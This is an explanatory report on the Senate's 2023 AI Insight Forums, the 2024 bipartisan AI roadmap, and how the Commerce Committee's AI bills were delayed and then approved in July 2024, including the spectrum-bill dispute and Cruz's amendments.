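# The Senate Commerce Committee, Schumer's AI Insight Forums and the 2024 Senate AI Roadmap

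## How the AI Insight Forums worked alongside the Senate's committees

In the autumn of 2023 four US senators held nine private meetings, the AI Insight Forums, where invited experts discussed artificial intelligence in front of senators and their staff. The forums had no power to write or approve a bill. In May 2024 the four hosts published a 31-page roadmap that left it to the Senate's standing committees to draft AI law. Much of that work fell to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which approved ten AI-related bills on 31 July 2024.

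The forums' four hosts were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer was majority leader, the head of the party that controlled the Senate. The four called themselves the AI Working Group, and the press sometimes called them the "AI Gang".

### How a bill reaches the Senate floor

A new bill normally goes to the committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee responsible for its subject. That committee may hold hearings, where witnesses testify and answer members' questions. It may then hold a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which bills get a markup and when, and most bills never get one.

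After the committee vote, the majority leader decides which of the waiting bills get time on the Senate floor. Opponents can prolong debate unless 60 senators vote to end it, so a leader with a narrow majority usually needs votes from the other party.

Senators call this route regular order. In a floor speech, *Regular Order Process*, Thune (2023) praised it for letting many members shape a bill and letting the public watch. Regular order is customary but not required. Senate rules also let a leader put a bill on the calendar without sending it to committee, so committee members pay attention when a leader starts his own policy process.

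In 2023 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the Commerce Committee, and Ted Cruz of Texas led the minority side as ranking member. The committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official record of a 2023 hearing, lists fourteen members on the majority side and thirteen Republicans, so Cantwell could not lose a single vote from her side if the parties split. Young was the only one of the four forum hosts on the committee. John Thune of South Dakota, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, was also a member.

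The Commerce Committee's remit covers much of AI policy. It oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods, and handles much of federal science policy. It is also responsible for consumer protection, including oversight of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, and for communications and transport, including self-driving vehicles. After the first forum, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Reacts to Senate Artificial Intelligence Forum* described Commerce as the committee that would oversee legislation affecting the AI industry. That description was somewhat too broad, since copyright belongs to the Judiciary Committee, elections to the Rules Committee and weapons to Armed Services.

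### Schumer's argument for a new process

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Half of the speech set out what he called the SAFE Innovation Framework, whose aims for AI policy were security, accountability, protection of democratic foundations and explainability, all in the service of innovation. The other half was about procedure. According to the transcript from CSIS (2023), Schumer said that Congress had almost no legislative history on AI to work from, and that even experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He argued that hearings suited such a subject badly because each senator asks about something different for five minutes at a time, and he warned that "by the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new."

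The roadmap from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later added, as a reason for the forums, that AI does not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. A forum could bring together a union president, a chip manufacturer and a civil rights lawyer without senators first having to settle which committee chair had the right to invite them.

In Axios' *CEOs tell senators*, Schumer compared the plan to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing and authorised more federal research. Under the plan, AI legislation would follow the same path, with both parties involved and committees using the technical information gathered in the forums. The 2022 law grew partly out of a research bill that Schumer and Young had sponsored and that the Commerce Committee, under Cantwell, had marked up in 2021.

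Schumer promised throughout that the committees would stay in charge. In the June speech he called them the "key drivers" of the response to AI, and he listed Cantwell first among the chairs who would develop proposals. He had already asked those chairs to look for common ground with their ranking members. But in the spoken version he added that they would do this "once they hear from our forums". *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, the prepared text, does not include that condition. The difference is small, but committee members would soon want to know whether they were supposed to wait for the forums. Schumer's timetable left little time for that, since he said legislation would take months rather than years.

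### What happened in the room

Three briefings for senators preceded the forums. Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* dates the first to 13 June. The briefings included the first classified session for all senators devoted only to AI. The forums took place between September and December, and the roadmap's appendix lists their dates and participants.

| Date (2023) | Topic | Participants listed |
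|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 |
| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
| 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
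| 6 December | National security | 21 |

A few people came twice, and the roadmap puts the total at more than 150 experts. The figure for the first day probably includes stand-ins. Axios (2023) reported that Schumer had asked executives who could not stay for the afternoon to send a senior deputy, and the list includes both Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nick Clegg, also of Meta.

The first forum ran for two sessions of three hours each. Each speaker had three minutes on a subject of their choice, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the four hosts then guided the discussion. All other senators were encouraged to attend but could not make remarks or question the speakers, according to a notice obtained by Axios (2023). The forum was closed to the press and the public.

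In his best-known question that day, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. But participants split over how to regulate it, according to Miller (2023) in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to build on existing bodies such as NIST. That choice mattered a great deal to the Commerce Committee, which already oversaw NIST.

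Later forums were shorter, and some participants felt they had too little time. The session on high impact uses gave sixteen people two hours, and Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, told Miller there had not been time to speak again about discrimination in banking. Several people in the room said that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of the time, partly because speakers could talk more freely than at a hearing. At the forum on AI risks, Schumer asked all seventeen participants to say, in thirty seconds or less, how likely they thought highly capable AI was to end in disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. At a hearing, senators could have pressed them on their answers.

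Attendance also fell after the first forum, which more than 60 senators attended. Miller's lists for 8 November, 29 November and 6 December name eleven, five and seven senators besides the hosts, all of whom caucused with the Democrats except Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Cantwell is listed only on 8 November, and Cruz is not listed for any of the three dates. Senators' staff could also attend, and staff do most of the drafting, so these numbers understate how much reached the committees. Still, the near absence of Republicans other than Rounds and Young was a weakness for a project that depended on support from both parties.

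### Objections to the format

The loudest complaints were about secrecy. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, said in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) that billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress could do it in public. She said the Senate already had a way of hearing from them, in which witnesses sometimes testify under oath and senators can ask hard questions. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend and wanted the executives to testify openly. He saw the event as a chance for large companies to shape the rules in their favour. Two more Republicans criticised the forum the next day. According to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023), Marco Rubio of Florida was unsurprised that big companies favoured regulation, since only they could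 afford to deal with regulators.

The organisers mainly defended the guest list. Young challenged the critics to name anyone who should have been on it. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and disagreed, and that labour leaders, civil rights activists and academics would also attend. Cruz, a critic of the technology companies, called Warren's objection "odd" and said that senators should hear from everybody and make up their own minds. The roadmap later explained that the forums were closed because the hosts wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge one another. Axios reported after the first session that Schumer was open to holding future forums in public, but the whole series stayed private. The roadmap eventually linked to participants' written statements from the second forum onwards, so outsiders could read those but not the exchanges.

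None of this really answered Warren's point about questions. The better answer is that the forums did not replace hearings. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified before a Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September and attended Schumer's first forum on the 13th. Most of the chief executives at that forum faced no such public questioning that week.

Thune complained instead, in his floor speech of 7 September, that Schumer was taking AI away from the committees that dealt with such issues every day, and that the result might be a bill "created by the leader exclusively". As evidence he quoted Schumer saying that the committee process "won't suffice". Schumer had said in June that hearings played an essential role but would not suffice on their own, so the quotation made the plan sound more hostile to committees than it was. Thune's underlying worry was still reasonable, because Schumer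 had spoken of "comprehensive legislation" without saying who would write it, and as majority leader he could have taken his own text to the floor. The four hosts did introduce a bill that autumn, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, but it was modest, consisting mostly of reports and analyses, along with a programme to reward people who find security flaws.

### The committees did not wait

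On the afternoon of 12 September 2023, the day before the first forum, the Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee held a hearing on transparency in AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the senior Republican. Ten senators attended, including Cantwell and Young. The four witnesses, much less famous than the next day's guests, were the head of a software trade group, a dean from Carnegie Mellon University, the director of the human rights organisation WITNESS and a policy executive from another industry association.

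The hearing dealt with matters that a committee could turn into bills. Hickenlooper described a letter that he and Blackburn had sent to technology companies about their use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the dangers of AI systems. Cantwell described a call to a family in Washington State from a scammer who used AI to imitate their daughter's voice and demanded $10,000. She said she planned to introduce legislation on detecting AI-generated media. She and Blackburn both wanted a federal privacy law. That day, Thune and Hickenlooper also wrote to the White House science office urging federal standards to help consumers recognise AI-generated content.

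Members could question the witnesses in public and send them written questions afterwards. Cruz, who is not listed as present, sent questions to three of the four witnesses. The resulting public record runs to more than ninety pages. The committee and the forums drew partly on the same people. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, both from Washington think tanks, submitted statements to the subcommittee and later spoke at forums.

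That week also gave some support to Schumer's argument about jurisdiction. Axios noted that the Commerce and Judiciary hearings took place at the same time, so senators on both committees had to go back and forth between them. Still, the committees were active. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*, Schumer had counted eight AI hearings before the forums began, and by mid-October he put the year's total at more than 15.

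When the last two forums ended on 6 December, Rounds told reporters that each committee should now decide which parts of AI it wanted to take up, as Miller recorded. He also said the group had "five or six" bills in view, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), but would not say which.

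## What the roadmap asked the committees to do

The four hosts published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum. The recommendations fill about 16 of its 31 pages and are grouped under eight headings that match the subjects of the second to ninth forums. The rest is mostly introduction, lists of participants and summaries of the discussions. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counted more than 80 recommendations.

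### Deference to the committees

In the roadmap's introduction, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group said it had aimed from the outset to "complement" the usual committee process. The senators addressed most of their requests to "the relevant committees" and named only the Appropriations Committee, which divides up federal spending. They drafted no bill text and set no deadlines. They offered their ideas for consideration "in the 118th Congress and beyond", when the 118th Congress had less than eight months left.

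Among other things, the roadmap asked every committee to work closely with the others, seek outside advice and agree on shared definitions of key terms. But it did not assign the individual recommendations to anyone, so a chair could ignore one without openly refusing it, and two chairs could claim the same one.

### How strongly the senators worded each request

The senators' firmest request for legislation was for "passing the CREATE AI Act", which would authorise the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers computing power and data. They also cited five other bills, with varying degrees of support. For instance, they supported one section of a bill on financial regulation and said they were "encouraged by" another bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how automation affects jobs. The Hill's *Schumer urges committee chairs to advance AI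 bills* therefore wrongly reported that the roadmap endorsed no specific legislative proposals.

When the senators asked committees to "develop legislation", they assumed a law was needed but left its contents open. They used this wording for child sexual abuse material made with AI and for research into the risks of AI systems. "Consider legislation" was weaker, because a committee could consider a bill and decide not to write one. The senators used this wording for a ban on social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour.

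In their most tentative requests, the senators asked committees only to find out whether a law was needed. They wanted committees to "explore whether there is a need" for a centre where AI companies and the government could share information about risks, and to consider whether new or clearer standards were needed to hold developers and deployers legally accountable for harm.

A summary can easily lose these differences. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, sorted the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. They put liability under new legislation, although the senators had not decided that liability required a new law. The senators generally wrote firmly about money and research but cautiously about new duties for companies.

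### What fell to the Commerce Committee

Ten subjects fell largely within the Commerce Committee's reach.

| Subject | What the senators wanted | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Authorise and fund it, and let researchers in all 50 states take part | Names a bill to pass |
| Grand challenges | Fund competitions to solve hard technical problems with AI | Cites two bills as models |
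| NIST and its AI Safety Institute | Pay for AI testing facilities, the institute and overdue work on NIST's buildings | Asks for funding |
| Data privacy | Pass a strong, comprehensive federal law | "Supports", without naming a bill |
| Self-driving vehicles | Set a federal framework for testing and deployment | "Continue their work" |
| Testing and auditing | Develop standard ways to test AI systems for risks, and commercial auditing standards | "Support efforts" |
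| Intimate deepfakes | Address the sharing of fake sexual images without consent | "Supports consideration of legislation" |
| Public awareness campaign | Teach people to use and recognise AI | "Consider legislation" |
| Transparency | Set a coherent approach to what the public learns about AI systems | "Consider developing legislation" |
| Content provenance | Encourage companies to attach information about where a piece of media came from | "Consider developing legislation" |

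Commerce shared responsibility for some of these with other committees. A bill making intimate deepfakes a crime could go to the Judiciary Committee, for example, and the funding requests ultimately depended on the Appropriations Committee.

The request on provenance covered makers of cameras and microphones as well as makers of generative AI software, so that genuine recordings could also carry information about their origin. The senators asked committees to consider whether online platforms should have to preserve that information, but let the platforms choose whether to display it.

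The senators urged companies not to release AI systems that failed to meet industry standards. They wanted committees to consider basing rules on what a system could do, and to use indirect measures only where tests of its capabilities fell short. They also asked for a framework specifying when the law should require an evaluation before release. The framework was probably the most far-reaching idea in Commerce's jurisdiction because it could have led to mandatory testing of the most capable models, though the senators did not propose that requirement themselves.

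Privacy was different because a bill already existed. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, pointed out that Cantwell's proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, had attracted substantial attention. The senators supported a privacy law but did not mention Cantwell's bill. They listed what a law should address, including data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary), consumers' rights over their data, and data brokers.

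### The $32 billion and export controls

The roadmap's most prominent number was a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. The Appropriations Committee was mainly responsible for reaching it. The Commerce Committee can write a bill that authorises a programme and recommends a budget for it, but Appropriations drafts the bills that provide the money.

The figure came from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission wanted spending to rise from $8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The 2024 fiscal year was more than half over when the roadmap appeared. According to the roadmap's appendix, everyone at the second forum agreed that the government should spend at least as much as the commission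 had proposed.

The senators asked Appropriations and the executive branch to reach the $32 billion target through the regular budget "as soon as possible". Until then, Appropriations and the relevant committees were to draft emergency funding to close the gap. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer shortened this to a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding", which makes the emergency request sound larger than it was. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) reported that he also expected defence to need about as much again, although the roadmap gives no figure for defence. BABL AI's *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, a company web page with notes from the summer of 2025, still described the $32 billion as aspirational.

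The roadmap's requests on export controls fell mainly to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The Senate's standing rules give that committee responsibility for export controls, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts foreign sales of advanced chips and other sensitive technology, is part of the Department of Commerce. The roadmap asked for an examination of whether the bureau needed new powers, including whether security mechanisms built into high-end AI chips were feasible. It also asked for work on when, if ever, the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems themselves.

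### Why the group chose separate bills

Schumer had spoken of comprehensive legislation in June 2023, but a week before the roadmap came out, he said the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", according to the transcript in Washington AI Network's *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview With Tammy Haddad* (2024). His main reason was that committees were moving at different speeds. A set of election bills was almost ready, and he described Cantwell's committee as "pretty well along", while the committees on health, housing and education were further behind. He hoped some bills would pass by the end of the year, though "maybe not most".

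Separate bills also had a political advantage, because a senator who objects to one part of a package has a reason to oppose all of it. But each bill needs its own time on the Senate floor, and popular measures can no longer help difficult ones pass. In the same interview, Schumer cited the CHIPS and Science Act as his model, although that law had combined many programmes in one bill.

Leaving the drafting to committees also answered Thune's 2023 complaint about a bill written by the leader alone. On the day of the release, Schumer said that the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap* quotes him as adding that anything the Senate accomplished would have to be bipartisan and would come from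 the committees. In Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*, Young called the roadmap the most comprehensive set of bipartisan recommendations on AI that the legislative branch had ever issued.

### How people received it

Technology companies and their trade groups mostly liked the roadmap. TechNet, a network of technology executives, praised its support for the AI Safety Institute and NAIRR, and Richards noted that many recommendations matched the Chamber of Commerce's own. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected about twenty statements, many from people who had spoken at the forums, and found civil society groups' reactions almost uniformly negative.

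Critics often complained that the roadmap offered little on harms AI was already causing, especially discrimination. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, noted that "bias" appears only three times, twice in the appendix, which is correct if "biased" is counted. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to a sentence that only acknowledged that "some have concerns" about unequal effects on different groups. But the same page says that civil rights law must apply to AI systems, and that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires people to understand how a decision was made. The roadmap asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and fill them "as needed", which gave them a basis for acting but put little pressure on them to do so.

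Other critics wanted concrete proposals. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, who had spoken at the forum on AI risks, called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper" of things to consider or explore. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, another research group, told a roundtable that she had mostly read "send to committee to consider" in the roadmap, The Hill reported. Schumer replied that the group was not delaying, since committee work had always been the next step. In a joint statement, Kak and Myers West called the forums a "stalling tactic". The process took a long time, but the committees were free to write bills throughout, so the forums alone cannot explain the lack of laws.

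The most convincing defence came from Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had attended the first forum and was disappointed with the result. She told Roll Call that the group was unlikely to advance specific legislation in an election year, and that a bipartisan group had written a "guidance document" for senators, many of them facing re-election. Votes in the Rules Committee that day supported her view. The committee approved three bills on AI in elections, all with sponsors from both parties, but most of its Republicans opposed two of them, according to The Hill.

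Still, the limits of agreement do not explain all of the roadmap's omissions. Schumer strongly supported all three election bills on the Senate floor that day, yet the roadmap mentions none of them, not even the one for voluntary guidelines on AI in elections. The four senators named bills that funded research, and they could have named one that set a modest safeguard. The critics were right that the roadmap was lopsided, even if some of them wanted more detail than the four could have agreed on.

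The senators asked committees to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how much danger it would pose. The roadmap's introduction also refers to "potential doomsday scenarios", and its summary of the eighth forum describes disagreement over "catastrophic and existential risks". Roll Call's report that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks was therefore inaccurate, although the word "extinction" does not appear. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thought several provisions gave too much weight to apocalyptic risks.

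The senators asked committees to investigate the policy implications of releasing models openly, keeping them closed, or doing something in between. They made only this one request on the subject and took no position. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said there was "no serious discussion of open source", which was fair if "serious" meant more than a single neutral request.

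Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the work starting in committees in her statement to Miller and Hendrix, but found it slow and diffuse. She thought the real test was whether the four senators would now help deliver the roadmap's safeguards.

### Schumer's meeting with the chairs

On 22 May, a week after the roadmap's release, Schumer called the committee chairs together. He said in *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs* that he had urged them to "report out" legislation, meaning approve bills and send them to the full Senate. He wanted bills that would widen access to AI, curb harmful bias, counter deepfakes and protect workers, among other things.

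Schumer's statement was a firmer request than the roadmap. For example, the four senators had asked committees only to explore how AI might affect some groups differently, whereas Schumer now asked for bills to curb bias. But he gave no dates and did not say which committee should take up which subject. He also mentioned only the chairs, although he had called on ranking members as well in his floor speech a week earlier. Cantwell had good reason to want Cruz's cooperation because her majority on the Commerce Committee was so narrow.

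## Disputes over control and the delays before the July 2024 vote

By the time Schumer met the committee chairs in May 2024, senators and their staff had been complaining for months that his AI process interfered with the committees' work. The sharpest complaints about territory came from people who would not give their names, and Cantwell does not appear to have criticised the process in public. Her committee postponed several votes that spring, mainly because of a separate dispute over radio frequencies.

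### Cantwell's public statements

Schumer first announced his plans for AI legislation in mid-April 2023, two months before his speech at CSIS. According to Politico's *'It's got everyone's attention'*, almost nobody else in Congress knew about them beforehand, including unnamed "key committee leaders". Asked about the announcement, Cantwell told Politico that there were "lots of things that people just want to clarify", and that members would make many proposals and her committee would look at all of them. Politico took this as a sign that she was keeping her options open, and said she could stand in Schumer's way, since she had almost single-handedly blocked a House privacy bill the year before. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on her committee, said senators should be willing to cross the usual committee boundaries on AI.

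Cantwell sounded warmer once the forums began. In a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, she called the first one "historic". Axios reported that she also said it was speeding up her committee's work by gathering so many important people's views, and that Congress could finish AI legislation within a year. But NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit* reported that Thune called the forum "flashy" but inefficient and repeated his call for regular order.

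By January 2024 Cantwell expected her own committee to advance legislation that year, she told Communications Daily for *Senate Committees Take Lead After Schumer Wraps up AI Forums*. She wanted to put into practice many parts of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, especially those involving NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department. Rounds said in the same article that the forums' hosts had intended the committees to take the lead "from day one".

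### Complaints about territory and timing

The roadmap came out later than expected. Rounds had told Axios that it could appear as early as March, but by April the likely date was May. One unnamed source told Axios that "basically everyone" outside the group of four was unhappy with the process, and that people on the committees saw "a little bit of bogarting" (hogging) of territory by the four. A Senate staffer described the report as a delayed "green light", and said the committees already knew what they could do and were losing time for hearings and floor votes. Other staff had expected their senators to see more of the report in advance.

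These remarks show that some people were annoyed, but they are weak evidence of how many. Axios did not say which committees its sources worked for, and nothing connects them to Cantwell. The only named office that sounded dissatisfied was that of Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Commerce Committee. It said only that it had sent Schumer its priorities and that committees would keep working. Schumer's spokesperson, Allison Biasotti, replied that the senator was proud of the committees' work and wanted the forums and roadmap to support it.

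Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, made a stronger criticism under his own name. He told Communications Daily in January that Schumer had created a period of more than a year in which "nothing really can happen", because the majority leader sets the agenda and had said the Senate was not ready to move a bill. John Beezer, a senior adviser to Cantwell, lent this some support in February when he said in Axios' *Hill staffers chart path for AI legislation* (2024) that Schumer's coming paper could serve as the "starting gun". He expected the paper within weeks, but it took three months.

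But Cantwell put two AI bills on the committee's agenda for 1 May, two weeks before the roadmap came out. In 2023, while Schumer was still preparing or running the forums, senators had introduced three of the ten AI bills that the committee eventually approved. Winters was probably right that Schumer's plans made an early floor vote unlikely, but those plans do not explain why the committee did not vote in May or June.

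### The 2024 calendar

Most of the reasons below come from Cantwell or her spokesperson, Tricia Enright, as Axios and other outlets reported them.

| Date (2024) | Planned business | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Markup of 13 bills, including two on AI and the spectrum bill | Cantwell withdrew all 13 the night before | Too many amendments to the spectrum bill; Axios instead cited an aviation bill |
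| 16 May | Markup of telecom, social media and marine bills, among others | The committee called it off | Too many members had scheduling conflicts |
| 22 May | Markup of at least four AI bills, according to unnamed sources | The committee never announced a session | None; Enright had said nothing was scheduled |
| 12 June | Markup of the spectrum bill | The committee moved it to 18 June | Members needed time to read late changes |
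| 18 June | Markup of the spectrum bill | The committee cancelled it the night before | Cantwell blamed Cruz |
| 11 July | Hearing on privacy and AI | It took place | |
| 31 July | Markup of 33 bills, including ten on AI | It took place | |

The Benton Institute's *Executive Session* (2024) lists two AI bills on the 1 May agenda, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. Cantwell and Young had written the second to give NIST's AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The two explanations for that day's delay are compatible, since the Senate was busy with a large aviation bill that Cantwell was also managing, but her own account is better evidence. She said in Communications Daily's *Cantwell Eyes Potential Changes to Spectrum and National Security Act* (2024) that members had filed a "bunch of amendments" that would have taken too long to work through. Senators had filed 24 amendments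 to the spectrum bill alone.

The 16 May session would have taken place the day after the roadmap's release. Its agenda, listed in Hill Heat's *Markup of Sea Turtle, Marine Debris, Landslide Preparedness, Red Snapper* (2024), shows how much other business also needed the committee's time.

The 22 May session may have been only a tentative plan. Axios reported it citing unnamed sources, who also said some of the bills did not exist yet, including one from Hickenlooper on auditing AI systems. On 22 May, Schumer was urging the chairs to approve AI bills.

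At the July hearing, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, Cantwell tried to restart progress on legislation. Axios reported that she told reporters afterwards she wanted to mark up her privacy bill and some AI bills by the end of the month, but would not say which AI bills. J.D. Vance, an Ohio Republican on the committee, said he doubted the case for regulating AI and thought rules would entrench the largest companies.

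### How the spectrum bill held up the AI bills

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that phone networks, broadcasters and military radars use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to auction rights to parts of it, but Congress had let the agency's auction authority lapse more than a year earlier. Cantwell's Spectrum and National Security Act would have restored that authority for five years. It also would have let the FCC borrow $7 billion from the Treasury for the Affordable Connectivity Program, an internet subsidy for poorer households that had just run out of money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Markup of ACP Bill Postponed a Third Time* (2024).

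A rival bill from Cruz and Thune would have required the government to find at least 2,500 megahertz of valuable mid-range frequencies for private or shared use within five years, and it would not have spent the auction money on other programmes. Cruz said Cantwell's bill offered companies too little spectrum and authorised $20 billion of borrowing for Democratic priorities. The Defense Department, which uses many of the mid-range frequencies, worried about giving up too much spectrum.

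In June, Cantwell reached an agreement with the Defense and Commerce departments and the chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Enright gave this as the reason for postponing the 12 June vote. But the agreement lost Cantwell support. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, one of the Republicans most likely to vote for her bill, complained in Communications Daily's *Cantwell 'Not Giving Up' on Spectrum and National Security Act* (2024) that she had changed the bill substantially at the last minute.

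Republicans then prepared amendments that had little to do with radio frequencies. Some would have denied the internet subsidy to college protesters and to households with undocumented immigrants. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *On the Senate Floor, Cantwell Calls for Bipartisanship*, another would have cut off National Science Foundation money to universities that let transgender athletes compete. Democrats facing close elections would have had to vote on them publicly.

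Cantwell cancelled the 18 June session and accused Cruz of "stoking culture wars". Cruz accused her of negotiating behind closed doors and trying to push through a partisan bill. Both had a point. The amendments looked designed to cause trouble, but Cantwell may also have lacked the votes. She said all 14 members on her side would have supported the bill, but Jon Tester of Montana would not commit to it when reporters asked, and Gary Peters of Michigan said his vote would have depended on which amendments passed. The election gave Republicans another reason to wait. In Roll Call's *Senate spectrum bill markup scrapped over partisan differences* (2024), the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist advised them not to "tie President Trump's hands" so late in the year.

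The spectrum bill directly delayed the AI bills on 1 May, because Cantwell had put them all on one agenda and withdrew them together. The connection was less direct after that. The spectrum bill was the only item on the 18 June agenda, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), so Cantwell could have scheduled a separate vote on AI. But Young, whose own bills were waiting, told Axios that the spectrum negotiations had delayed them. An unnamed Senate aide said that Republicans disappointed by the Pentagon agreement were "throwing sand in the gears", which also slowed the AI bills.

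The same dispute nearly disrupted the 31 July markup. The transcript of a Forbes video shows that the committee had approved five of the ten AI bills when Wicker called up a broadband bill. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, then proposed an amendment to auction some spectrum to pay for removing Chinese equipment from rural phone networks. Cantwell asked him to wait until September so that the committee could finish its other bills. He refused, saying that there had been "so few markups" and that this bill was actually moving. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, responded with an amendment to provide $7 billion for the internet subsidy. Both amendments passed after about half an hour of argument, and the committee then approved the remaining AI bills.

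### Who blamed whom

In June, Axios asked several Republicans on the committee why technology bills were moving so slowly. Cruz, Vance and Ted Budd of North Carolina all blamed Schumer. Vance said that he liked working with Cantwell and that the committee had produced good bills that had not received a vote on the Senate floor, but this could not explain why AI bills were still stuck in committee. Cruz also weakened the case against Schumer by telling Axios that "it is the chairman that controls the markup". Budd wanted more time to study the AI bills and objected to the committee scheduling votes at very short notice and then cancelling them.

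Biasotti said Schumer wanted the AI bills out of committee as quickly as possible and was working closely with Cantwell. Enright said Cruz's opposition had made the spectrum bill "a tremendous challenge" to finish. Both were speaking for their bosses, but Schumer's public behaviour fits what they said. Axios' *Commerce delays spectrum markup again* (2024) reported that when the spectrum vote collapsed on 17 June, Schumer accused Cruz of obstructing the committee "with petty partisan culture wars". Schumer and Cantwell did not publicly disagree about the pace of AI legislation.

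Cruz had claimed on 1 May that all but one of the postponed bills would have passed unanimously by voice vote. If he was right, the committee could have approved two AI bills three months earlier if Cantwell had set the spectrum bill aside. But Budd's wish for more time suggests that agreement was less complete than Cruz claimed, and by July Cruz was trying to rewrite one of the two AI bills.

### Cruz's amendments

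Before the 31 July markup, an unnamed industry source told Axios that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of the committee's time. The figure is credible because senators number their amendments to each bill separately, and those Cruz called up that day included his tenth to one bill and his fifteenth to another.

Cruz's most sweeping proposal would have replaced the full text of the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on federal AI rules drawn from Biden's executive order, the White House's voluntary Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or similar documents. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The amendment had no co-sponsors, and Cruz never called it up for a vote. It would have limited federal agencies, unlike the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected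 99 to 1 in 2025 (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025).

Cruz forced votes on three narrower amendments to the same bill. The first would have barred the government from requiring environmental assessments of AI, and the second would have repealed the executive order. Both failed 14–12 along party lines. Cantwell pointed out that nothing else in the legislation before the committee dealt with the order.

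The third concerned agreements with foreign governments on regulating private companies' AI. It failed 15–11 when Young joined the Democrats. Cruz first said that it would stop agencies from making such agreements without "notifying Congress", but the text he then read out required both chambers to approve each one. Cantwell objected that it would delay an agreement with Japan to study new aerospace materials, but the text probably would not have covered that agreement.

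Cruz based his case on regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He said that wealthy AI companies exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the result. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act that week. But the bill was a poor example of regulatory capture because, as Cantwell told the committee, it created no new requirements for companies.

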